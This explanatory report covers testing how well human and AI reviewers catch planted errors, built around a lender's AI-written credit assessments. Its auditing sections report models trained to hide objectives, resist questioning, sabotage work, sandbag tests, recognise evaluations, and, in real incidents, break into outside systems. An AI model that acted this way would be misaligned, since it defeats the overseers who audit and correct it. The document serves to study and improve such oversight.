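The simplest faulty model is the usual one with a small program that alters its results. The program could multiply every property value by 1.04, or subtract leases from debt before the model writes its commentary. The controllers know exactly what the fault is, and reviewers can't detect it from the writing style. The controllers should first run the shadow copy unaltered for a few weeks, so that reviewers have normal output to compare with. The usual precautions for containing planted errors matter more here because every output is false.

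The controllers record four results:

| What to record | Example of a disappointing result |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone identifies the pattern | Analysts correct nine property values but treat each as a separate mistake |
| How many outputs pass first | A second reader finally reports the pattern after 260 assessments |
| Whether anyone finds the cause | The team blames a falling property market |
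| Whether anyone traces the affected past work | The team rechecks this month's assessments but not last month's |

The nine corrections would count as nine catches in an ordinary planted-error test, but here they are little evidence that review works, because the other 251 assessments passed review with the same fault.

Finding the cause matters because the obvious repair may be wrong. Suppose half the properties are shops, and the model overvalues shops by 8% but values everything else correctly. The average bias is 4%, but cutting every value by 4% would leave the shops overvalued and the other properties undervalued.

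To trace past work, the lender needs a record of which model version produced each figure and which assessments used that figure. Many organisations may discover during the test that they have no such record, which is useful to know even if nobody notices the fault.

One replacement is a single trial, no matter how many outputs it affects. The controllers should therefore try several different faults and count each as missed if the team hasn't found it by a set deadline. Even if the team finds five out of five faults, the true miss rate could be as high as 45%, by the formula in the section on statistics. Some runs should use the normal model without a fault, because blaming the model in every run wouldn't show that the team can detect faults.

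### Checks that use many outputs

If the team fails the test, closer reading is unlikely to help much. The lender needs a check that looks at many outputs together. It has four main options:

| Check | Main strength | Main weakness | How soon it can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a random sample independently | Finds faults that were there from the start, and measures them | Takes skilled labour, and can miss faults in small groups | Weeks |
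| Plot results on a control chart | Shows when something changed | Treats an old fault as normal | Weeks to months |
| Apply a second method to every case | Covers all the outputs cheaply | Doesn't show which method is wrong | Days, once built |
| Compare with outcomes | Doesn't depend on anyone's estimate | Covers only some cases, often years later | Years |

Independent recalculation should start from the source documents and use a definition of debt from the lender's policy or accounting rules. Someone who follows the instructions written for the model may also leave out leases and confirm the wrong figure.

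A random sample can also miss a fault that affects only a few cases. Suppose 5% of the properties are hotels, and the model overvalues them by 20%. The average bias across all properties is then 1%, which is one standard error in a sample of 100 and could easily be due to chance. If the lender samples 25 hotels separately, the standard error is 2% and the bias is ten standard errors from zero. The lender should therefore draw separate samples from groups where the model might behave differently, such as unusual industries or reports in other languages.

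Walter Shewhart developed **control charts** for manufacturing at the Bell telephone companies in the 1920s. A chart shows the average of each new batch, with limits usually set three standard errors above and below the normal level. If the lender verifies 25 property values a week, the standard error is 2% and the limits are 6% either side of zero. A new bias of 4% has a 16% chance of pushing any one week's average over the limit, so detecting it takes about six weeks on average. Limits this wide give a false alarm only about once in 370 weeks.

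The lender could instead chart figures that nobody has verified, such as the average ratio of property value to loan size. This is nearly free, but a rising property market would change the chart in the same way as a faulty model. Either kind of chart is most useful when a supplier updates the model, because the lender knows when to look for a change. But if the model has ignored leases from the start and the lender sets the normal level from its output, the chart will look steady despite the error.

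A second method can detect a consistent bias even if it is crude. For example, the lender could multiply each property's floor area by the local price per square metre. Even if this estimate has a random error of 25% for individual properties, the average gap between the two methods across 1,000 properties has a standard error of only about 0.9%, so a 4% bias would stand out. The lender would then have to find out which method was wrong. If the second method is another AI model, the two models may share a fault, and the comparison could miss it.

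Outcomes are the most independent evidence. When a borrower defaults and the lender sells the property, the lender learns what a buyer will pay. But these sales are few and unrepresentative, and a hurried sale may bring in less than the property is worth. The lender can partly allow for this by comparing how far sale prices fall below the model's valuations with the shortfall on properties valued before it introduced the model.

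Most organisations should probably start by recalculating a random sample, which can reveal an old fault within weeks and show how large it is. Adding a control chart of the same verified values then takes little extra work.

### Auditing games

AI developers have run experiments much like the whole-model replacement test. In an *auditing game*, one group deliberately trains a fault into a model, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The faults are usually hidden goals or habits rather than wrong figures. Researchers call a model *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers didn't intend.

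*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a game in which four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score an AI model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong and ended answers with film recommendations. A person reading one recipe would see only an odd ingredient, but the teams had to find the common cause of many seemingly unrelated oddities. Three of the four teams succeeded.

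People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same game to AI investigators, which could start afresh each time. A single investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, often because it fixated on an early guess. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the investigators, so the success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model. The most useful tools searched the training data and examined the model's internal workings, but a lender that buys its model from a supplier usually can't do either.

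Questioning the model may not be enough. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the auditing game model from one that anybody can download. An automated interrogator often got it to reveal its objective before they trained it to resist questioning, but almost never afterwards.

In a larger set of games, success varied with the fault. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or inventing citations. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts, with ten guesses each time. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied opening passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. The chat-only investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare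 in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. With some tools, the investigator obtained good evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it, much like analysts who correct nine property values without suspecting the model.

### When averages hide the fault

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated system generated about 2,100 test conversations with the models. Bowman, who does similar work in real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

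The average scores would have revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had left clear evidence in individual conversations, including statements that they intended sabotage, but it was hard to spot among thousands of conversations in which all the models sometimes behaved oddly. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

This is the opposite of the property example, where each estimate looks fine and only the average shows the problem. An average tends to reveal a small fault that affects every output, but it can hide a serious fault that affects only a few. The lender therefore needs to calculate the average error and have somebody read the most extreme cases.

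Auditors did much worse when the other side tried to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to pick out models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Two of the five models did, and the other three had harmless quirks meant to distract the auditors. After 160 hours, the team had classified only one model correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly accusing all three benign models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right. One team and five models are too few for a reliable rate, but the false accusations are a good reason to include harmless changes in a replacement test. A team may react to anything unfamiliar, such as a new writing style, without having found a fault.

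In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues published *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. It is the primary report on "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. Pistillo and colleagues cite it as evidence that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish such models from those that companies deploy. They don't give scores or the number of evaluations, so the result shows that a faulty model can pass but not how often this would happen. They attribute the problem to models getting better at hiding misalignment and recognising evaluations.

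Some independent evidence supports the second explanation. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models could reliably tell alignment evaluations from ordinary use when asked to. Real incidents are also consistent with the experiments. After Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits hadn't warned of misalignment that severe.

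### How far auditing resembles reviewing analyses

These results don't give the lender a catch rate for its own analysts, whose task is harder in some respects than the auditors'. Auditors know that the model itself may be faulty and can choose what to ask it. An analyst is looking for mistakes in one assessment, has a deadline, and sees only the borrowers who apply.

In other respects, detecting a consistent error is easier than finding a hidden goal. A company's debt has a correct value under a given accounting definition, while auditors looking for a hidden goal often have no correct answer to compare with. If a model leaves out leases by mistake, the error also isn't deliberately concealed, so the model won't behave better because somebody is recalculating its figures. If the lender worries that a model behaves differently under test, the lender can recalculate a random sample of assessments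 the model has already completed as ordinary work.

In an experiment closer to reviewing analyses, people made decisions with the help of an AI agent. The researchers had secretly assigned the agent an option to favour, and according to Pistillo and colleagues, people chose that option 86% of the time. This suggests that a consistent slant in an AI's advice can get past the people who have the final say, although 86% isn't a miss rate, because some of them would have chosen the option anyway.

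The lender can borrow a technique from auditors and choose the model's inputs. It takes a real company report, makes a copy with an extra 50 million of lease obligations, and adjusts the totals to match. It then gives the model both versions in separate sessions. If the lender's policy counts leases as debt, the debt figure for the altered copy should be 50 million higher. If the two figures are the same, the model is leaving out the leases, however plausible each assessment looks. A few such pairs are enough to expose a consistent fault, but only if somebody has thought to test for leases.

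## How well do AI reviewers catch errors made by other AI models?

In 2026 tests, the best AI reviewers caught about 70% to 80% of the errors that researchers planted in scientific papers. The protection a similar reviewer would give the lender depends on where it is used in the workflow and whether it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft.

### Screening, advising and replacing

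An AI reviewer can *screen* the drafts by deciding which ones an analyst sees. It can *advise* the analyst by listing possible errors alongside the draft. Or it can *replace* a human reviewer, such as the lender's second reader.

Screening by an AI reviewer limits what the analyst can catch. Suppose the model produces 1,000 figures, 20 of them wrong, and the AI reviewer escalates 100 figures to the analyst, including 14 of the wrong ones. If the analyst catches 12 of those 14, the analyst's catch rate is 86%, but the workflow's is only 60%. Six of the eight missed errors were never escalated, so even a perfect analyst could have caught only 70% of the 20 errors.

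Screening may still be worthwhile. If the same analyst would catch only half the errors when reading all 1,000 figures, screening lets the lender catch more of them with a tenth of the reading. It also raises the share of wrong figures in what the analyst reads from 2% to 14%, which may help the analyst stay alert. To test whether screening helps, the controllers have to plant errors before the screening step, and specialists have to check a random sample of the figures that the AI reviewer didn't escalate.

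If an AI reviewer only advises the analyst, the analyst still has the whole draft and can find errors the AI missed. But the analyst may assume that a draft without warnings is correct. If the AI replaces the second reader, nobody at that step can catch the errors it misses or dismiss its false alarms.

### Catch rates and false alarms in 2026

Three benchmarks published in 2026 give catch rates for that year's models. Two are the collections by Litvak and by Zubeldia's team that supplied earlier examples of planted errors. For the third, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics.

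| Test | Best reviewer | Weakest reviewer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | GPT-5.5, 71% | 30% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, 72% | 12% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical, 71% | About 2% | Below 10% for most systems |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5, 81% | About 2% | Below 10% for most systems |

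GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model. OpenAIReview, despite its name, is an open-source program from the University of Chicago that can use models from several companies. Skepthical combines models from three companies. Zubeldia's team built it, so an independent test would be useful.

The choice of model made a large difference. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to request a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. A 978-line set of instructions raised Claude to 53% and Gemini to 37%, but barely changed GPT-5.5's result. Tools also helped with some errors; with the same instructions, Claude caught 79% of the numerical errors on its own and 91% when it could write and run code. The lender therefore has to test the complete set-up it will use, including the instructions and tools.

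Specialised products weren't necessarily better than general-purpose models. Two small models tuned to review machine-learning papers caught under 3% of the errors, even in that field. In the Chicago test, the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 27%, while GPT-5.5 caught 60% with a single simple prompt. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Reviewer3 is designed to list only its most important comments. That may suit an editor better than a firm that needs every error corrected.

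OpenAIReview raised GPT-5.5's catch rate from 60% to 72% by reading the paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. This helped most with flawed experiments and false claims, where the evidence may be several pages away. It hardly helped with small changes to equations, and it still missed more than half of them.

AI reviewers may also be better at catching errors in a document's main message than in its details. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) mapped how the claims and evidence in 257 conference papers depended on each other, then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the main claim. Reviewers caught a smaller share of the contradictions that were farther from the main claim. At the lender, an AI reviewer might flag a draft that calls a heavily indebted company low-risk but miss a wrong repayment date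 in a note.

False alarms are harder to compare. The rate of "below 10%" comes from unaltered papers, where complaints about mathematics were the main source of false alarms. It doesn't directly estimate how often an AI reviewer would flag the lender's correct figures, because a referee chooses what to comment on, while the lender's reviewer has to pass or flag each figure.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers in which Litvak had planted 100 errors, or about 51 per paper. Many of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have been right, because the papers had other faults, but somebody would have to check them. In a public trial of OpenAIReview, users voted on 690 of 27,587 comments and disliked 283. An AI judge classified 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms, and another 92 as trivial or as unreasonable requests for detail. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments,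 so these figures can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

These catch rates may also overstate how well AI reviewers would do for the lender. Language models wrote the planted errors in the astrophysics, machine-learning and Chicago tests, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that such errors may be easy for language models to spot. The papers containing the planted errors were also mostly correct. A strong model's own mistakes may be harder to catch, as in Zhou's study, because the rest of the draft tends to fit them.

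### Noticing, locating and repairing

An AI reviewer can correctly reject a draft for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects solutions in which experts have identified the actual error. The solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, code, law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Some errors are natural mistakes by AI models, some were written by experts, and some were introduced by a model and reviewed by experts.

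In the version presented at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, Recchia and colleagues asked AI models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. This table shows how often the best model identified the same error as the experts, next to a human baseline:

| Material | Best AI model | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written answers to difficult medical questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
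| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | 40% | 26% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% (one expert) |

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are out of date, but the gap between noticing an error and identifying it is still instructive. On the second row's arguments about programs, the best model scored 0.97 out of 1 for judging whether an argument was right, but it identified the problem in only 77% of the wrong ones. It did much worse when an argument reached the correct verdict for bad reasons. The lender could face the same difficulty with a draft that rightly calls a borrower risky but relies on a misread debt figure.

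Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement about what counts as the error. On a set of hard science questions, the researchers gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the experts' only 79% of the time. The same problem may partly explain the low human baselines. Another AI model marked the answers, and automatic marking can miss correct ones. In Teo's study, the AI judge recognised only about 87% of the contradictions that one review system had found.

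Locating an error in a long document is harder than judging a short solution. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify the text containing a planted error that undermined one of a paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best model they tested, included the right passage in its top three suggestions for 19% of the 713 errors and in its top ten for 39%. This imprecision adds work for an analyst, who would have had to check seven more passages per paper to raise the chance of finding the error by 20 percentage points. Newer models may do much better.

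These benchmarks don't measure whether an AI reviewer can repair the error, which Lavinda's chatbot failed to do even after noticing a wrong unit. The lender should therefore score noticing, locating and repairing separately. If the AI reviewer can edit drafts directly, the controllers also need to check any changes it makes to figures that were already correct, since analysts may never see the originals.

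### When two models make the same mistake

A second AI model can repeat the first one's mistake, especially if the two learned from similar data. Suppose one model extracts the lender's debt figures, another extracts them again as a check, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The chance that a figure they agree on is wrong depends on how often they make the same mistake, and it is still 10% if their mistakes are always identical.

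The answer depends on how often they fail on the same documents and how often they then give the same wrong figure:

| If the two models... | Both wrong | Same wrong figure when both are wrong | Shared figure is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail independently and rarely choose the same wrong figure | 1% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Fail independently but often choose the same wrong figure | 1% | 42% | 0.5% |
| Fail on the same documents half the time | 5% | 42% | 2.4% |

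In the last row, both models are right on 85% of documents and give the same wrong figure on 2.1% (5% × 42%). They therefore agree on 87.1% of documents, and 2.4% of the figures they agree on are wrong (2.1 ÷ 87.1). Agreement still reduces the chance of error from 10% to 2.4%, but the lender would release about 15 times as many wrong figures as it would expect from the top row.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% at random. More accurate models had more similar errors. Models from the same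 company also agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other, after adjustment for accuracy and other characteristics.

Buying the second model from a different supplier therefore helps less than the lender might hope, and it can make almost no difference. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

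Some of this overlap comes from the questions rather than the training data. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, people who don't know the subject will choose it too, but the comparison with chance treats all wrong answers as equally likely. The cause makes little difference to the lender, because an unclear column heading that misleads both models still produces a false agreement.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and fail independently will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91%, they are halfway from chance to perfect overlap:

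similarity = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The researchers' own measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

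Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

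Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kim's percentages, because chance agreement depends on the number of options. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

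Combining reviewers works better when a person can check what each one finds. Litvak's best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Nguyen and colleagues raised the catch rate from 72% to 83% by combining six models. In both cases, an error counted as caught if any model found it, whereas a majority vote would have discarded errors found by only one. Running the same model three times found no additional errors in Litvak's test, although he didn't vary the settings that make its answers more random.

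Pooling also combines the false alarms. The 11 systems in Litvak's results together made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. The lender could check every flag from two or three reviewers, but probably not from 11.

### What AI reviewers find that people miss

AI reviewers can still catch more errors than people. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues describe how contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded their changes. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review the code. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many as CriticGPT did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones.

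In that experiment, people caught more errors with the AI's help, and adding a person to the AI reviewer mainly reduced false alarms. In an even earlier experiment, by William Saunders and colleagues in 2022, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see an AI's criticisms, according to the 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws*.

*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a comparison of human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams checking published social science. The AI-led teams were substantially worse at finding coding and data errors, particularly when a mistaken idea caused the code to mishandle the data. A similar error in the lender's case would be the model's code dividing a full year's debt payments by six months' earnings. The comparison dates from 2025, so current models might narrow the gap.

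People and AI reviewers also look at different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared the comments of human referees and three AI systems on 70 papers. On average, the two groups both flagged 7 paragraphs per paper, people alone flagged another 9, and the AI systems alone flagged another 15. People wrote 80% of the comments about broad matters such as novelty, while the AI systems concentrated on claims, experiments and mathematics. Nobody established which comments were right, so these figures don't measure how many errors each group caught.

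*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI reviewers as advisers, in which the AAAI-26 conference added one labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers without replacing any human reviewer. In a survey of the conference's reviewers and the senior researchers above them, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

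These are opinions from people who chose to answer, but the last figure should still concern the lender. An analyst can ignore a valid point that an AI reviewer raises, and the reviewer's catch rate alone doesn't account for this.

### Testing reviewers separately and together

The lender can measure both problems by giving the same planted errors to each reviewer separately and to the combined process. AI reviewers can check every draft in a fresh session, provided they can't search earlier sessions. Analysts would remember an error, so the controllers should randomly assign some to review each draft alone and others to review it with the AI's comments. The controllers should include the same verified drafts in every condition to measure false alarms.

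Suppose the lender tries two AI reviewers on 60 errors, of which an analyst working alone catches 30:

| AI reviewer | Caught alone | Caught among the analyst's 30 misses | Caught by the AI or the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the drafting model's family | 36 | 12 | 42 |
| From another family | 33 | 18 | 48 |

The reviewer from the other model family catches fewer errors on its own but more of the errors that the analyst missed. It looks like the better choice if its false alarms are no worse, but the analyst missed only 30 errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

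The last column assumes that the analyst accepts every correct warning. If analysts who see the other family's comments catch only 40 errors, the process is losing about eight, because they dismiss correct warnings, read less carefully themselves, or both. The controllers can tell these causes apart by recording which errors the AI flagged. If analysts dismiss correct warnings, the lender might show fewer comments or link each one to its source. If they miss errors they would have caught alone, the lender could have them read the draft before they see the comments.

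The choice of errors can distort this comparison. A reviewer from the same family as the drafting model may easily spot a digit that a controller changed by hand, yet share the model's misunderstanding of leases. The test should therefore include natural errors from the lender's audit, or close copies of them. It should also include omissions, because every error that all the systems in Litvak's test missed was an omission. A third or fourth AI reviewer may be of little help in catching the missing warning from the auditor, so the lender needs to know whether its analysts would notice the omission.

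The controllers should also record the date and the exact version of each AI reviewer. Litvak notes that suppliers can update several of the models he used without changing their names. After an update, the lender can test the AI reviewer on the stored errors again at little cost, since GPT-5.5 reviewed each of his papers for about 30 cents. Repeating the combined test takes analysts' time, so the lender could save it for updates that change which errors the AI reviewer catches.

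## Who runs or requires these tests?

US regulators require planted tests at airports and in clinical laboratories, but the best-known rules on reviewing AI output or official analysis do not. Some require only that somebody review the work, which a signature could satisfy. Others require the review to be effective or meaningful, usually without defining what would prove it. None of the five sets of rules and guidance in this table requires an organisation to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch.

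| Rule or guidance | Must somebody review the work? | Must the review be effective? | Must the catch rate be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | The system must make effective oversight possible | No |
| Aqua Book, UK government analysis | Yes | The checks should match the risk | No |
| UK data-protection law | Not always, but extra safeguards apply to decisions made without human involvement | The involvement must be meaningful | No |
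| US guidance on banks' models (2011) | Yes | Yes, through "effective challenge" | No |
| ICD 203, US intelligence analysis | Yes, through evaluation of finished products | It sets standards for the analysis, not for the reviewers | No |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* page summarises the duty as designing these systems to allow human oversight. DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act* reproduces the wording, which requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. A provider could plausibly comply by showing reviewers the evidence behind each output and letting them reject that output, even if one customer's reviewers then missed most errors.

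Louise Yorke (2026) of University College London writes in *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services* that the customer, or deployer, has its own duty to give its overseers competence, training, authority and support. These help people catch errors but don't guarantee that they will, as Qazi's results with AI-trained physicians showed.

The Act requires providers to test a high-risk AI system itself against suitable metrics and thresholds that they set beforehand. But Yorke finds that organisations still make important choices about how to carry out and evaluate human review.

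Providers must also enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can put a warning in its manual, but it doesn't control how many drafts a bank gives each analyst to review. A planted-error test at the bank would show how many of the planted errors analysts miss under the bank's working conditions.

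These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk list includes credit assessment only for natural persons, so it would cover a bank that scores consumers but not the lender's assessments of companies.

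The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives as one reason for the delay that the technical standards meant to help providers comply are late. A standard could specify how to test whether people can oversee a system, which Article 14 doesn't do.

Some security specialists already recommend testing overseers, but for their vulnerability to attackers. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) covers attempts to deceive, bribe or threaten them. Most of the researchers work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The paper recommends training that includes simulated phishing, and continuous *red teaming*, in which an independent group imitates attackers. A reviewer who recognises every fake email may still approve an analysis with a wrong debt figure. But an organisation that already runs such exercises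 has people who know how to plan an authorised deception and could help with a planted-error test.

### British guidance for public bodies

Yorke analysed 37 current documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, that set out how public bodies should check or record their use of AI. Both sets require or recommend testing and human oversight. The closest thing to a planted-error test that she describes is in a 2025 British government testing framework, which recommends checking whether non-technical users can identify hallucinations, bias and off-topic answers. It also recommends testing the triggers that hand a case to a person and the mechanisms for overriding the AI. These checks are advisory, and Yorke reports that the British documents seldom specify what should happen after a failed check.

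In the same framework's example, a system passes if reviewers judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The result depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose 30% of the outputs are wrong, and the reviewers catch half of the errors and raise no false alarms. They will judge 85% of the outputs acceptable, and the system will pass. If they caught every error, they would judge 70% acceptable, and the system would fail. The organisation therefore needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch before it can interpret the result.

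Other British guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers. Yorke tested a version of this approach on 1,200 questions that members of Parliament had put to the prime minister. GPT-4o sorted the questions into 21 topics under eight sets of instructions and settings. Yorke's rule flagged an output for review if the model's probability for its top topic was below 99%, measured at one point in the output, but nobody carried out the reviews.

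| Instructions | Outputs flagged | Agreement with human coders, all outputs | Agreement, unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Reason step by step first | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

The model was about equally accurate in both cases, but if the human coders' labels are correct, these figures imply that the rule would have sent reviewers about 65% of the wrong labels in the first case and about 2% in the second. Even perfect reviewers could have caught no more than that. When the model reasons first, the procedure may read the probability before the model has reached its answer, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an organisation could truthfully claim in either case that people check its uncertain outputs.

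The Treasury's 2015 Aqua Book covers government analysis more generally. It followed a review of government models after mistakes by the Department for Transport contributed to the collapse of a rail franchise competition in 2012. The book separates the roles of the person who commissions the analysis, the analyst, and an assurer who checks that the analyst has done suitable quality checks. Those checks should be proportionate to the risk. With these roles, a department would have an obvious person to authorise a planted-error test and another to run it, but the book doesn't require or recommend measuring a catch rate.

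UK data-protection law requires extra safeguards when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on an individual is solely automated, meaning that no person was meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, warns in its guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Override rates alone can't show whether they did. A respectable catch rate on planted errors, with few false alarms, would be better evidence.

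### Effective challenge in banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two US bank regulators, issued guidance in 2011 on the risks of relying on models. They asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. Whether the challenge is effective depends on these people's incentives, competence and influence.

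Effective challenge demands more than a sign-off, because it covers both finding a fault and getting it fixed. But a bank can document its reviewers' qualifications, independence and seniority without knowing how many faults they would find. It could test this directly by giving reviewers a shadow copy of a model with a known fault, such as leaving leases out of debt. This would match the guidance more closely than a batch of misread figures, since the reviewers' job is to challenge the model itself. Regulators can revise or replace such guidance, so a bank should check which version its supervisor currently applies.

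### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for analysis at US intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. Agencies must also evaluate finished products against the standards.

These evaluations could expose a report that overstates its confidence or fails to describe its sources. They are less likely to expose an AI summary that leaves out a contrary report, unless the evaluator checks the original material. They also take place after a report is released. An agency could use them to find the kinds of error its reviewers miss, then plant errors of those kinds to measure how often reviewers miss them.

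Published research provides little evidence of how well people check AI in this field. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, mostly of AI systems that gather and analyse publicly available information. More than 20 of the studies list hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often it happened in a complete open-source intelligence system. It found a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers can't reproduce. Even if that figure were reliable, it wouldn't measure how many of the system's errors analysts catch.

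Palmieri and colleagues also find that researchers have concentrated on collecting and analysing information, largely neglected verification, reporting and decision support, and rarely included evaluation by human analysts. Yet they conclude that the most defensible arrangement for now is to have AI help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting. That may be the best choice available, but it relies on people to catch errors at a stage that few of the studies examined.

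Tests can also make AI look more capable than it is. On a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, GPT-4o scored 91.25%, against an average of 72.24% for 30 human experts. In another study, which followed the work of real analysts, no model described complex attackers or wrote reports well enough for analysts to accept them. A test of reviewers could mislead in the same way. If an agency gives its analysts a short passage and asks whether it contains an error, the agency won't learn whether they would find that error while preparing a long report.

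Palmieri and colleagues chose their studies partly by expert judgement, so another team might assemble a different set. The review also covers published work, and an intelligence agency that tested its own analysts might well keep the results secret.

### Review at AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI use many AI agents in their own research. Automated monitors check what the agents do, and people review a small selection of what the monitors flag. In their November 2026 report, Pistillo and colleagues use the companies' figures to estimate that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity.

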